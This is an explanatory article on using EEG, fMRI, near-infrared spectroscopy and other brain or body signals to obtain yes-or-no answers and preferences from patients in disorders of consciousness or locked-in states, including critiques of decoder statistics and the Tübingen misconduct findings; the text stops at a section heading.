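# Neural and Physiological Signals as Evidence of What a Person Wants

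## The patients, the signals and the steps from a signal to a wish

Some people are awake but cannot speak, gesture or, in the worst cases, move their eyes. Illness or injury has cut the brain off from the muscles, or has damaged the brain so badly that nobody at the bedside can tell whether the person is aware. For about two decades, clinicians and engineers have tried to get answers from such patients by recording their brain or body activity when someone asks them a question. The usual tool is a brain-computer interface, a system that records brain activity and turns it into an output such as a tone, a letter or a yes. The system uses a decoder, an algorithm that assigns a recorded signal to a category such as yes or no.

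A nurse may give or withhold a painkiller because of that yes, and some researchers have proposed asking patients about life support in the same way. The strength of the yes as evidence depends first on the patient's condition, which is harder to establish than one might expect.

### Conditions that resemble one another

Neurologists divide consciousness into wakefulness and awareness, as *The neuroethics of disorders of consciousness* (Young, Bodien and colleagues, 2021) explains in detail. Wakefulness is the level of arousal, usually indicated by open eyes. Awareness is the content of consciousness, and examiners can look for it only indirectly, through responses that seem intentional. A dreaming person may be aware without being awake.

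The disorders of consciousness are coma, the unresponsive wakefulness syndrome and the minimally conscious state. In coma both wakefulness and awareness are missing, and few survivors stay in it for more than 10 to 30 days. In the unresponsive wakefulness syndrome the patient's eyes open again, but their behaviour shows no sign of awareness. Doctors have called this the vegetative state since 1972, and many still do. A European task force proposed the newer name in 2010, partly because the old one sounded insulting. A patient in the minimally conscious state shows slight or fluctuating signs of awareness, such as occasionally following a simple command or tracking a moving object. Yes-or-no responses count as a sign of awareness even when they are wrong, so a patient in this state can clearly be answering questions but give unreliable answers. A patient leaves the category only by communicating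 accurately or using objects properly.

Cognitive motor dissociation occurs in more than one of these categories. *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Communication in Patients with Disorders of Consciousness* (Schiff, Diringer and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for patients who follow commands in their brain activity but show no behavioural response to them.

A person in the locked-in state can look much the same at the bedside, but is fully conscious and almost totally paralysed. The typical cause is damage to the front of the pons, the part of the brainstem through which commands to the limbs and face travel. The person can usually still blink and move their eyes up and down. In *The locked-in syndrome* (2002), a survey of 44 French patients, stroke accounted for 86.4% of cases and head injury for the rest.

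People in the completely locked-in state are paralysed and have lost every voluntary movement, including control of their eyes. Most patients in research on this state have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that drive the muscles. A ventilator keeps some of them alive long after they can no longer breathe on their own, and a few then lose their eye movements too. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* (Gobert, Merida and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of patients in Europe and 30% in Japan receive the tracheostomy this requires. The number of people who ever reach this state therefore depends partly on local medical custom.

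Doctors often confuse these conditions. Young and colleagues report that about 40% of patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome at the bedside may be minimally conscious. *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* (Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville and colleagues, 2018) lists the comparisons behind such figures. In one, a standard behavioural scale detected signs of awareness in 18 of 44 patients who had been labelled unresponsive. In another, using the same scale five times revealed awareness that a single session had missed in 22 of 62 patients.

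Locked-in patients in the French survey waited about 78 days on average for the right diagnosis, and Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues (2009) report in *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome* that several patients waited more than four years. A relative was the first to notice that the patient was conscious in 55% of cases, and the treating physician in 23%. Doctors can mistake a deliberate blink for a reflex. Some patients are also drowsy in the early weeks, so part of the delay may be due to real unresponsiveness. Lack of textbook knowledge does not seem to be the main problem. In *Diagnostic and ethical challenges in disorders of consciousness and locked-in syndrome*, a survey of 503 German neurologists, 94% of those who read a written description of a locked-in patient made the correct diagnosis, although the telling signs are already picked out in a written description. The same neurologists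 ranked finding out what patients want among their hardest tasks.

Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues describe a man who had a car accident in 1992. Six weeks later, a nurse reported that he had moved his right hand on command. His diagnosis did not change, and he was treated as unconscious for the next two decades, without physiotherapy or speech therapy, until his roommate's family began to suspect that he was aware. Seven examinations in one week showed that he could follow commands, and in two of them he answered simple questions accurately.

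People can also overestimate how aware a patient is. Gobert and colleagues examined two men with end-stage ALS who seemed to be completely locked-in. They played each man a series of tones with a few odd ones mixed in, and asked him either to count the odd ones or to think about something else. Three months after he had last communicated with his eyes, one man's brain responses still changed with the instruction. Ten months later they no longer did, and the other man never showed a reliable difference. Both men had shrunken brains with low energy use throughout, a pattern closer to unresponsive wakefulness syndrome than to an intact mind in a paralysed body. Two patients cannot show how common this is, and the researchers concede that no test can firmly prove the absence of awareness. But these cases cast doubt on the assumption that everyone in the last stage of ALS is fully conscious and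 needs only a better machine to communicate.

### What the instruments record

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Most systems for these patients use it because it tracks changes within fractions of a second and works at the bedside. But the skull blurs the signal, so EEG is poor at locating activity. Imagining a movement changes the strength of two rhythms over the brain's movement areas, at roughly 8 to 12 and 18 to 26 cycles per second. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026) uses this change in its tests. Other systems detect the P300, a wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after someone notices a rare or relevant stimulus.

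Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a strong magnetic field and radio waves to detect the increase in oxygenated blood that flows to active areas of the brain. It locates activity far more precisely than EEG does. But blood flow takes seconds to respond, so each answer is slow, and the patient has to lie still inside a scanner that few nursing homes will ever own.

Near-infrared spectroscopy tracks the same blood response with light. Sources on the head shine near-infrared light through the skull, and sensors measure how much comes back, which varies with the oxygen in the blood. The equipment can be brought to the patient, but its light reaches only the outer layers of the brain, and the blood response is as slow as it is in the scanner.

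Surgeons can also place electrodes inside the skull, either on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography) or in the motor cortex, where a small array records the firing of groups of cells. The signal is clearer because it doesn't pass through bone. *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces* (Glannon, 2014) lists infection, bleeding and changes in the surrounding tissue among the risks. Consent is also a problem, because someone has to give it before the patient has the device that might have let them give it themselves.

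The body also produces signals. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, and the heart speeds up or slows down. Electromyography detects electrical activity in a muscle even when it is too weak to cause visible movement. Schiff and colleagues advise clinicians to try muscle signals first if the patient has any muscle activity left. They use skin, heart and pupil measurements mainly to judge whether a patient is stable enough to test. These measures usually change involuntarily, but people can learn to control some of them. Gosseries and colleagues describe a code in which a person thinks of a lemon to answer yes, which raises the pH of their saliva, or of milk to answer no, which lowers it. They illustrate it with results from one healthy volunteer.

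### A grimace and a nod

The lemon code turns a passive signal, which occurs without any intention to communicate, into a deliberate response, which the person produces in order to answer. The philosopher Paul Grice drew a closely related distinction in *Meaning* (1957), between natural and non-natural meaning. Spots mean measles in the natural sense, so if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean measles after all. Three rings on a bus bell have non-natural meaning, because they still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor miscounted.

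According to Grice, someone means something non-naturally by an act when they intend it to have an effect on an audience and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help bring the effect about. Acting deliberately is not enough. In one of Grice's examples, a child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping she will help. The child has shown her something but has not told her anything, because she would have responded the same way if she had seen its pallor by accident.

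In these terms, a grimace when a nurse turns a patient over is a natural sign, a nod is an act of communication, and brain activity can be either. Imagining your right arm moving has no natural connection with "yes". It works as an answer only because the patient and the tester have agreed on it and the tester takes it that way. For answers given by blinking, Gosseries and colleagues suggest one blink for yes and two for no, whereas *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the reverse. A patient who moved between wards that used different codes could have every answer reversed, so Gosseries and colleagues want everyone around a patient to use the same one.

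Natural signs need no prior agreement about their meaning, but people misread them. Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues (2019), in *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*, note that involuntary crying or laughter is common in locked-in patients, a known effect of brainstem injury. A visitor may therefore mistake such tears for grief.

The shape of a signal does not always show whether it is deliberate. A P300 can follow a surprising sound that the patient made no effort to attend to, or a word the patient chose to listen for. Testers have to design the test to tell the two apart, for example by keeping the sounds the same and changing only the instruction, as Gobert and colleagues did with tones. Even a clear success shows only that the patient can follow a command, and Schiff and colleagues stress that a patient may do so without having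 any working way to communicate answers.

### Three things called "what someone wants"

Even if the channel works, "she wants it" is ambiguous. It may describe a momentary desire, such as wanting to lie on her other side. It may describe a settled preference that lasts from week to week and fits with the rest of what she cares about. Or it may refer to a decision, such as consent, by which she authorises other people to do something to her.

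In Discover's *Vital Signs*, a physician describes Andrea, a locked-in woman who answered questions by putting out her tongue. She confirmed that she still wanted to die if she would never improve, but she was also convinced that therapy would return her to normal now that her doctors knew she was conscious. Her wish to die was real but conditional, and nobody had yet told her whether she would improve. Glannon doubts that yes-or-no answers alone can express the values behind a choice about life-sustaining treatment.

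They also limit a patient to the wants that someone else thinks to ask about. Doctors at first thought Philippe Vigand, a Frenchman, was unconscious. When he later got a letter board, the first thing he spelled out was "my feet hurt".

Vigand had earlier convinced his speech therapist by blinking four times when asked for 2 plus 2. This was a known-answer question, one whose answer the testers can check. His single reply was persuasive because reflexes seldom produce exactly four blinks, but a random yes-or-no reply is right half the time, so testers need many yes-or-no answers. The 2026 EEG study used 48 questions in a run. These included "Is your name …?" once with the right name and once with a wrong one, so that a patient or decoder that always answered yes could not score well.

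Testers cannot check the answer to a question about what a person wants, since only that person knows it. They measure accuracy on questions with known answers and assume that the patient stays as alert and the decoder as reliable when the subject changes to preferences. Even a wrong reply to a known-answer question is ambiguous, because the patient may not know the answer. The man who had been thought unconscious for 20 years could identify his own name but not his age or the date. Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues point out that he had been unable to read a calendar all that time.

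### Five links, and one question

To get from a recording to a decision, then, one has to establish five things:

1. The signal differs from noise.
2. The person produced it on purpose.
3. The person understood the question.
4. The answer expresses the person's preference.
5. The person has decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and communicate the particular choice.

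A request for a blanket needs only the first four. Consent to surgery needs them all.

In a hypothetical case, a woman who has had a brainstem stroke wears an EEG cap. She imagines moving her right arm to answer yes and her feet to answer no. A nurse asks, "Are you in pain?" and the screen shows yes. In each of the following versions of this scene, one step fails and the others work.

She may have been trying to say no. She was awake and understood the question, and she can decide about her own care. But her signal was faint that afternoon, and the decoder's "yes" came from a chance fluctuation.

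The signal may also have been real, but the patient did not send it deliberately. In that case, the nurse was stretching the patient's right arm while speaking, and the movement changed the same brain rhythm that the patient uses for yes. The patient had understood the question and was still getting ready to answer.

She may have answered clearly and on purpose but misunderstood the question. Her hearing is poor on one side, and she may have thought the nurse was asking about last night, when the pain was bad. Fully conscious patients can make this kind of mistake too. Voity and colleagues report that many locked-in patients have lasting trouble with complex sentences and working memory.

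The fourth failure comes from the question, which is about a sensation, when the nurse wants to know whether to give morphine. The woman is in pain, so her yes was accurate. But her daughter is coming at four, and she would rather hurt and stay clear-headed than sleep through the visit. A nurse who gives her morphine because she said yes has got her preference wrong. It would have been better to ask, "Do you want something for it?"

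Suppose the nurse does ask that, and the woman wants the drug. The doctor explains that the dose she needs could slow her breathing dangerously. She understands each sentence but cannot keep the risk in mind long enough to weigh it against the relief. Her yes is still good evidence that she is in pain and wants it to stop, and the staff should act on that. But they will need a surrogate, a person authorised to decide for a patient who cannot, to make the choice about the risky dose.

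## Answers from patients who appear unconscious

Before researchers can get an answer from a patient who appears unconscious, they have to show that the patient is conscious. They usually do this by asking the patient to do something a brain is unlikely to do unprompted, such as imagining a particular scene for half a minute and then stopping.

In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who had spent five months in what doctors then called a vegetative state. According to Scientific American's *Is Anybody in There?*, they first played her ordinary speech in an fMRI scanner, and her brain responded as a healthy volunteer's would. But a brain may process speech automatically, so this response could have been passive. They then asked her to imagine playing tennis, and activity rose in her supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements.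 When they asked her to imagine walking through her home, activity rose in areas that people use to find their way around. Casselman reports in Discover that she was asked to imagine each scene for 30 seconds after hearing the cue "tennis" or "house".

The psychologist Daniel Greenberg questioned whether she was aware, suggesting that the words "tennis" and "house" could have triggered the activity by themselves. Owen's team replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that the effect of hearing a word passes quickly, whereas her activity lasted for the whole half minute.

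The Psychologist reported two other worries from the neuroscientist Lionel Naccache. The patient had far fewer brain lesions than most people with her diagnosis, so findings from her case might not apply to them. Naccache also asked why she never moved on purpose if she was conscious and her motor pathways were undamaged. *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) offers a partial answer. It describes evidence from the neurologist Jan Claassen's team at Columbia University that, in cognitive motor dissociation, the brain regions for higher-order thinking lose contact with the regions that control movement.

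### Tennis for yes, the house for no

Four years after Owen's experiment, Martin Monti and colleagues used the two scenes as a code in *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010). They asked 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège to imagine tennis in one scan and the rooms of their home in another. These reference scans showed whether each patient could change their brain activity on request and, if so, what activity each scene produced in that patient's brain. Five patients could do so. When doctors re-examined those five at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three and none in the other two.

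The team then tried to get answers from one of the five, a man doctors had considered vegetative for about five years. They told him to imagine playing tennis if the answer was yes and walking through his house if it was no. Then they asked him questions such as whether his father's name was Alexander. After each question, he heard only the prompts "answer" and "relax". He imagined his chosen scene for about 30 seconds, rested for as long, and repeated this several times, so a single answer took roughly five minutes.

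The researchers compared the new scan with his two reference scans. They recorded a yes if it looked more like the tennis scan and a no if it looked more like the house scan.

This design addressed Greenberg's objection because the prompt was the same whichever answer the man gave. Hearing the name Alexander should not produce brain activity associated with imagining tennis unless the man has understood the question and is using the code.

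The man's brain activity matched tennis when the team asked about Alexander and the house when they asked whether his father's name was Thomas. Both answers were correct. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury*, a later review, reports that he answered five of six questions correctly. On the sixth, the last of the session, neither region became active enough for the team to read an answer. He may have fallen asleep, missed the question or decided not to reply.

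A guesser would get five out of five once in 32 attempts on average, so the score alone is fairly weak evidence. The evidence is stronger because each answer consisted of several long periods of activity in the expected part of the brain, and because the team read every answer correctly when 16 healthy volunteers used the same code. All six questions were about the patient's own life and had known answers, so the experiment did not test what he wanted. Communicating with him at the bedside remained impossible.

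In this code, both yes and no take effort, so a patient who does nothing gives neither answer. The sixth question was therefore recorded as unanswered rather than as a no.

### A dispute over beeps

Owen's group later moved from the scanner to EEG. In *Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state* (2011), Cruse, Chennu and colleagues asked 16 patients diagnosed as vegetative to imagine either squeezing the right hand into a fist or wiggling the toes each time they heard a beep. The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish the two tasks on some of the trials and tested it on the rest. It did better than chance for three patients, labelling between 61 and 78% of their trials correctly, and for nine of 12 healthy volunteers.

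The problem was the order of the beeps, which came in blocks of 15, all for the same movement. EEG drifts over minutes, for instance as a patient gets drowsy, so trials a few seconds apart tend to look alike whatever the patient is doing. A decoder can then score well just by detecting which part of the recording a trial came from. In the worst case, 90 trials in six blocks provide little more evidence than six observations, and a score that would be impressive for 90 independent trials may be meaningless.

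Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues made this objection in the Lancet in 2013, after reanalysing the original recordings. After accounting for similarities between neighbouring trials, they found no reliable evidence that the three patients had followed the commands. Cruse and colleagues replied in the same journal and stood by their conclusion.

Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt 11 published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings from patients who had received no commands, so any apparent sign of command-following had to be false. The 2011 rule produced a false positive in about 2% of a new set of patients. This is four times the 0.5% that the rule implies, which is the kind of error one would expect if Goldfine and colleagues were right. But even at 2%, three or more false positives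 among 16 patients would still occur in only about one study in 270.

That calculation isn't conclusive, because the recordings came from other patients and, where a publication left a choice open, Gorenshtein and colleagues used the version with the fewest false positives. Still, it is hard to dismiss the three results as the product of a method that detects awareness indiscriminately.

An EEG test that Goldfine and colleagues had themselves published in 2011 did much worse, giving false positives in 23% of 703 patients because it too treated related measurements as independent. Correcting that error lowered the rate to 0.8% in new patients.

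### What a negative result is worth

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) pooled data on 353 adults tested at six specialist centres between 2006 and 2023. Each patient was examined with a standard behavioural scale and had an fMRI test, an EEG test or both within a week of that examination. The tasks varied between centres. Some patients were asked to imagine playing tennis, and others to imagine opening and closing a hand or to try to do it. The staff who did the behavioural examinations did not know the results of the brain tests.

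Of the patients, 241 did not respond to commands at the bedside. Sixty of these (25%) did respond in the scanner or on EEG, and so had cognitive motor dissociation.

About half of the 60 patients who followed commands already had a diagnosis of minimally conscious state because of other signs of awareness. Among patients who seemed completely unconscious, meaning those in a coma or with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the proportion was about one in five rather than a quarter (roughly 28 out of 140, calculated from the published percentages). The patients were also a convenience sample. Those who entered the study long after their injury had survived it and had access to a research centre, so they were probably more resilient than most.

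The other 112 patients responded to commands at the bedside or could speak intelligibly. Only 43 of them (38%) passed a brain test of the same ability, so the test was negative for 69 people who had shown an examiner that they could understand and respond.

Nobody can directly check how many unresponsive patients a test misses. But suppose that 40 out of every 100 can follow commands, and that the test detects 38% of those 40 and never gives a false positive. It will identify 15 of them and miss 25. The 60 who cannot follow commands will also test negative, so 25 of the 85 negative results will belong to patients who can. For a family, a negative result would lower the chance that their relative can follow commands only from 40% to 29%, yet it could influence a decision about life support.

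Bodien and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses. Squeezing a hand takes a moment, whereas the brain tests require the patient to remember an instruction and concentrate on it for minutes. The centres also set strict thresholds to avoid false positives, and these hide weak responses. Patients' awareness fluctuates in these conditions, so a test may take place when they are less aware. Even among healthy volunteers, the centres' methods detected a response in 70 to 100% of people, depending on the study. A patient whose injury has destroyed their understanding of speech would fail every time, however aware they were.

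The positive results are also open to doubt. fMRI and EEG identified the same patients barely more often than chance would predict, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both measure the ability to follow commands, they should mostly identify the same people. Fluctuating awareness could explain part of the disagreement, and the two methods may detect different abilities. But false positives would also lower the score, and a patient who takes two tests has two chances of getting a false positive. The share of patients with cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The centres recruited different kinds of patients and used different tasks and analyses, so it is impossible to say how much of that gap comes from differences between the patients.

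### Forty-eight questions in a run

A patient who can follow a command may still be unable to answer a question. Claassen, Kondziella and colleagues list the difficulty of identifying which patients could communicate through a brain-computer interface among the main gaps in research on cognitive motor dissociation.

The most ambitious attempt so far to find out is *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, the 2026 study by du Bois, Korik and colleagues with the paired questions about the patient's name. Of its 42 patients, 14 had unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, 17 were in the minimally conscious state and 11 were locked-in, one of them completely.

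In the first phase, patients imagined one of two movements on cue, such as lifting a weight with the right arm or moving the feet. Patients advanced to the second phase if the decoder could distinguish the two movements well enough. Eight of the patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome advanced, as did 13 in the minimally conscious state and 10 who were locked in. In the second phase, patients practised while listening to music or noise through headphones. The sound shifted towards one ear or the other according to the movement the decoder detected, so they could hear how they were doing.

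In the third phase, 28 patients answered questions. Each run had 48 questions, recorded by someone the patient knew, on topics such as the patient's life, their present situation, simple logic and numbers. After each question, the patient had five seconds to imagine the movement that meant yes or the one that meant no.

On average, the decoder labelled 76 to 78% of the questions correctly for patients with disorders of consciousness and more than 80% for locked-in patients. As a baseline, the researchers also applied the procedure to the last second before each answer period, where it labelled 54 to 65.5% correctly.

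The baseline figure should have been close to 50%, because during that second the patient was still hearing the end of the question and had barely had time to start answering. The excess most likely comes from how the researchers calculated accuracy.

For each run, the researchers tried 84 decoders, which combined two sets of electrodes, three ranges of brain rhythms, two time-window lengths and seven numbers of signal features. They kept the decoder with the highest peak accuracy and counted that peak as its accuracy. As is standard, they trained each decoder on five-sixths of the trials and tested it on the remaining sixth, in rotation, so that it couldn't score well by memorising the answers. But they also used the results on those test trials to choose the best decoder, which favoured decoders that had scored well by chance.

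If 84 people each guessed the outcomes of 48 coin tosses, the average guesser would get 24 right, but the best would typically get about 32, or 67%, by luck alone. Anyone who saw only the best score might mistake that luck for skill. Choosing the best of the 84 decoders would inflate accuracy by less than this, because many of them used nearly the same data and so were not independent like the guessers. Choosing the best moment in each run inflates accuracy further.

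Subtracting the baseline doesn't fully correct for the problem. Du Bois and colleagues looked for the best moment within 6.6 seconds of answer time but within only one second of baseline, and a longer search finds higher peaks by chance. Fixing the decoder and the moment on earlier runs, then scoring the decoder on new ones, would give a fair estimate. A broad search still makes sense for their purpose, which was to compare groups of patients and catch any sign of deliberate control. They also say that one cannot assume a decoder will perform as well from one run to the next.

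Gorenshtein and colleagues tested how often this kind of search produces false positives. They applied the rule for entering the second phase to their recordings without commands, and 22% of patients passed. Among patients in a coma a day after cardiac arrest, 27% passed, including 29 of the 83 whose brains showed almost no electrical activity. When they also required a comparison with shuffled labels, which du Bois and colleagues report separately, the rate in the first group fell to about 2%.

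These rates are rough. A second version of the analysis, written from the same publication, passed 96% of a sample of recordings, mostly because of one detail that the publication does not specify. The 22% figure also does not directly describe the actual patients, 74% of whom passed the first phase. But passing it is weak evidence that a patient was following the researchers' instructions.

A decoder could also get these questions right without reading a deliberate response. People's brains may react differently to "Is your name …?" when it ends with their own name than when it ends with a stranger's. Because each patient used the same imagined movement for yes throughout, a decoder trained on such questions could learn to recognise that reaction and ignore the movements. It would do well on known-answer questions but be useless for "Do you want the window open?", which has no right answer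 for the brain to recognise.

The locked-in patients offer some evidence against this. During the questions, their decoders relied more on the brain's movement areas than those of minimally conscious patients did, as expected if they were really imagining movements. The results in unresponsive wakefulness syndrome are harder to interpret. In the runs that beat the baseline, these patients surprisingly did slightly better on the questions than minimally conscious patients. Du Bois and colleagues suggest that the familiar voices engaged them, or that they were more aware than their diagnosis implied. Recognition without any deliberate answer would explain the result equally well. The researchers plan to vary which movement means yes in future studies, which should help distinguish these explanations.

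Even if the averages are right, a nurse can't tell from them whether to believe a particular answer. Du Bois and colleagues say that reliable single answers are still theoretical and need testing, although they think repeating questions might allow slow communication. They also advise caution with the question accuracies, because these rest on a snapshot of one case per group and were calculated after the sessions ended.

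### Speeding up a beep

Claassen's team at Columbia set patients a simpler task and gave them immediate feedback. The 41 patients were in intensive care, had suffered a brain injury a few days earlier and did not respond to commands. Each heard a beeping tone through headphones while a recorded voice asked them to change it by trying to open and close their hands. A computer analysed their EEG and adjusted the tone accordingly. According to Lenz (2026), in *Jeder Dritte im scheinbaren Koma steuert einen Computer mit Gedanken*, 13 of the 41 could control it.

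*Development of a brain-computer interface for patients in the critical care setting* (Eliseyev, Gonzales and colleagues, 2021) describes how an earlier version worked. The voice told the patient to keep opening and closing the right hand to speed up the beeps, or to stop to slow them down. Each period lasted a randomly chosen 15 to 50 seconds, and the voice repeated the instruction every 10 seconds in case the patient forgot it. The decoder classified the patient as trying to move or not ten times a second. If the patient was classified as trying, the beeps sped up a little, to a maximum of two per second. Otherwise, they slowed down.

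At the start of training, the computer nudged the tone in the right direction so that decoding errors would not discourage the patient. It withdrew this help over three minutes. The final ten-minute test used a fixed decoder and no help.

All five healthy volunteers controlled the tone, as did five of 14 conscious patients, one of whom was paralysed in all four limbs. None of the four unconscious patients did. The nine conscious patients who failed are another example of false negatives, and six of them were lethargic. To check for false positives, Eliseyev and colleagues compared each patient's result with what a decoder achieved after they had shuffled the labels on the samples. Consecutive samples overlapped by nine-tenths, and shuffling ignores this, so the objection that Goldfine and colleagues raised about neighbouring trials applies here too. Most of the patients still failed, so the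 threshold was not so low that anyone could pass.

*BCI could help comatose patients communicate* reports that in the 2026 study, every patient in whom a separate examination had detected cognitive motor dissociation controlled the tone. This agreement is much better than Bodien and colleagues found between fMRI and EEG, and makes it more likely that the tone test and the examination both detected a real ability. The patients who controlled the tone also regained consciousness and independence more often than the others. This helps in estimating a patient's chances of recovery, but it is weaker evidence of awareness than it may seem, because a less damaged brain could both recover better and produce signals that are easier to decode. Gorenshtein and colleagues warn against treating a link with recovery as proof that a test detects consciousness.

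The 13 patients had to understand an instruction, act on it and stop when told. They did not have to choose an answer, because the voice always told them which way the tone should go. Claassen calls the system "only a first step" in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) and hopes patients will eventually use it to report pain or hunger. Families suggested similar uses and asked that the recorded voice be a loved one's.

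A next step would be to let a fast tone mean yes and a slow one mean no, starting with questions whose answers are known. But patients slow the tone by doing nothing, so someone who had fallen asleep or had not heard the question would seem to have refused. Monti's patient, by contrast, had to imagine his house to say no.

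## Answers from completely locked-in patients

A person with ALS who becomes completely locked-in has usually been answering questions for years, first by speaking and later by moving their eyes. Their family knows that they were conscious when they lost their last eye movement, and assumes that they still are. But for a long time no brain-computer interface worked for anyone in this state, not even the EEG systems that locked-in patients with some remaining eye movement could operate.

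The Tübingen brain researcher Niels Birbaumer, who built one of the first such systems in 1999, suspected that these patients could no longer make the effort the systems required. He and a colleague proposed that people gradually stop forming intentions when nothing they intend ever happens, an idea they called the extinction of goal-directed thinking. His team therefore designed a task meant to take almost no effort.

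### Four patients, three of them "happy"

*Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of near-infrared spectroscopy on four people with ALS, aged 24 to 76, who were completely locked-in or on the verge of it. Each patient listened to recorded statements in the voice of a relative or caregiver, such as "Your husband's name is Joachim", and had 15 seconds to think "ja, ja" or "nein, nein" while the equipment tracked blood oxygen through 20 channels on the head. The researchers told them not to imagine the look or sound of the word. A session contained ten true and ten false statements. The researchers trained a decoder on statements with known answers and then used it on open ones, such as "You have back pain".

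The researchers reported that the decoder was right more than 70% of the time and that three of the four patients repeatedly answered yes to statements about having a good quality of life. The fourth, a 24-year-old woman, heard no open statements because the decoder had been too inaccurate for her. The press release, which PsyPost published as *Brain-computer interface allows completely locked-in people to communicate* (2017), described the participants as "happy". In PLOS's *Brain-computer interface restores communication to the completely locked-in*, Birbaumer said he hoped more patients would now choose a ventilator when breathing became difficult.

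The published figures were weaker than they looked, even before anyone questioned the data. The average accuracies left out every session that fell below the threshold for beating chance, which was 70% for a single session with live answers. For one woman, only half of the statements in those live sessions counted towards her average. Coin tosses scored this way would also produce a high average. They would match at least 14 of 20 answers in about one session in 17, and those sessions would average 72%.

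The live sessions also included the open statements, whose true answers only the patients knew. The researchers judged these answers by whether they stayed the same over time, seemed plausible to the family and agreed with one another. For example, they compared the answers to "I love to live" and "I rarely feel sad". A happy person would answer yes to both, but a decoder that had drifted towards yes would produce the same two answers whatever the patient was thinking.

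### Twenty gauges on one bridge

Martin Spüler, a computer scientist at Tübingen, could not reproduce the results from the team's published data. In *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019), he traced part of the problem to the order in which the team had calculated its averages.

The team tested whether blood oxygen differed between yes and no answers. Any two averages will differ a little by chance, so a statistical test compares their difference with how much the measurements vary anyway. The relevant variation here was between trials and between sessions, but the team removed it by averaging over the trials and then over the sessions. They then ran the test on the remaining variation, between the 20 channels, which was very small because the channels were all on the same head and recorded much the same thing.

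Suppose someone hangs 20 gauges from one bridge to find out whether a river runs higher on Mondays than on Tuesdays. After a few weeks, the Monday and Tuesday averages will differ slightly by chance, and all 20 gauges will show the same difference. Anyone who treats them as 20 independent measurements will wrongly conclude that the river's height depends on the day of the week.

Spüler checked the team's test by labelling the trials "yes" or "no" at random, so that there was no real difference between the two groups. The test still found a "significant" difference in all ten random relabellings. When he averaged over the channels first, which preserved the variation between sessions, the difference between the real yes and no trials was not significant for any patient. He also trained new decoders on the data from each of 42 days. They labelled 49.4% of trials correctly on average and did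 not do significantly better than chance on any day.

The 49.4% is slightly less conclusive than the relabelling test result because the team had not published all of its data or its decoder's exact settings. Spüler could only approximate the original procedure, and a different decoder might have found something.

In a response to his article, Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer (2019) objected that Spüler's order of averaging merged 20 channels into one, and they offered another analysis that did separate yes from no. Spüler had acknowledged that averaging over channels can hide an effect confined to one part of the brain, but he had also analysed each channel separately and found nothing. The objection also doesn't explain why the original test found differences between randomly labelled trials.

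### The misconduct findings and the settlement

In June 2019, a committee at the University of Tübingen found that Birbaumer and Ujwal Chaudhary, the study's first author, had committed scientific misconduct. According to Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, the committee's concerns included selective use of data and missing data. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, reached the same conclusion that September. According to DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), the team had not filmed all the examinations, although the published study implied that it had. The team had also analysed individual patients' data only in summary form, and had left out a large amount of data from all the patients without making this clear. In the study, the team had written that it eliminated no sessions from the analysis.

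The DFG barred Birbaumer for five years, and Chaudhary for three, from applying for its grants or serving as a reviewer, and demanded back some of the grant money. It did not rule on whether completely locked-in patients can communicate in this way, but according to Scientific American's *Prominent German Neuroscientist Committed Misconduct in “Brain Reading” Research*, an expert it had commissioned confirmed Spüler's findings. Birbaumer told the reporter that he stood by the work and that filming often had to stop so that someone could attend to the patient, for instance to suction saliva.

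PLOS Biology, which had published the study, first warned readers in an *Expression of Concern* (2019) that the data and conclusions might be unreliable. In December it issued one *Retraction* (2019) for the study and another for the response to Spüler.

Birbaumer sued the DFG in the Regional Court of Bonn in 2020, and they settled in 2022. According to a DFG statement (2022), both parties agreed that the DFG had conducted its procedure properly and according to its own rules, and that the sanctions against Birbaumer would end on 1 January 2023, about 20 months early. Because of the settlement, the court did not make a final review of the facts or a final ruling on the misconduct allegations, and each party kept its own opinion of them. Birbaumer had told a reporter that he had won and that the retraction would have to be lifted, but the DFG publicly contradicted him.

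No court has decided the allegations. The scientific objection does not depend on them, because the relabelling test would undermine the study just as much if the team had filmed every minute. The three patients may well have been happy, but the study provides no usable evidence that they were.

### Counting pulses and watching a light

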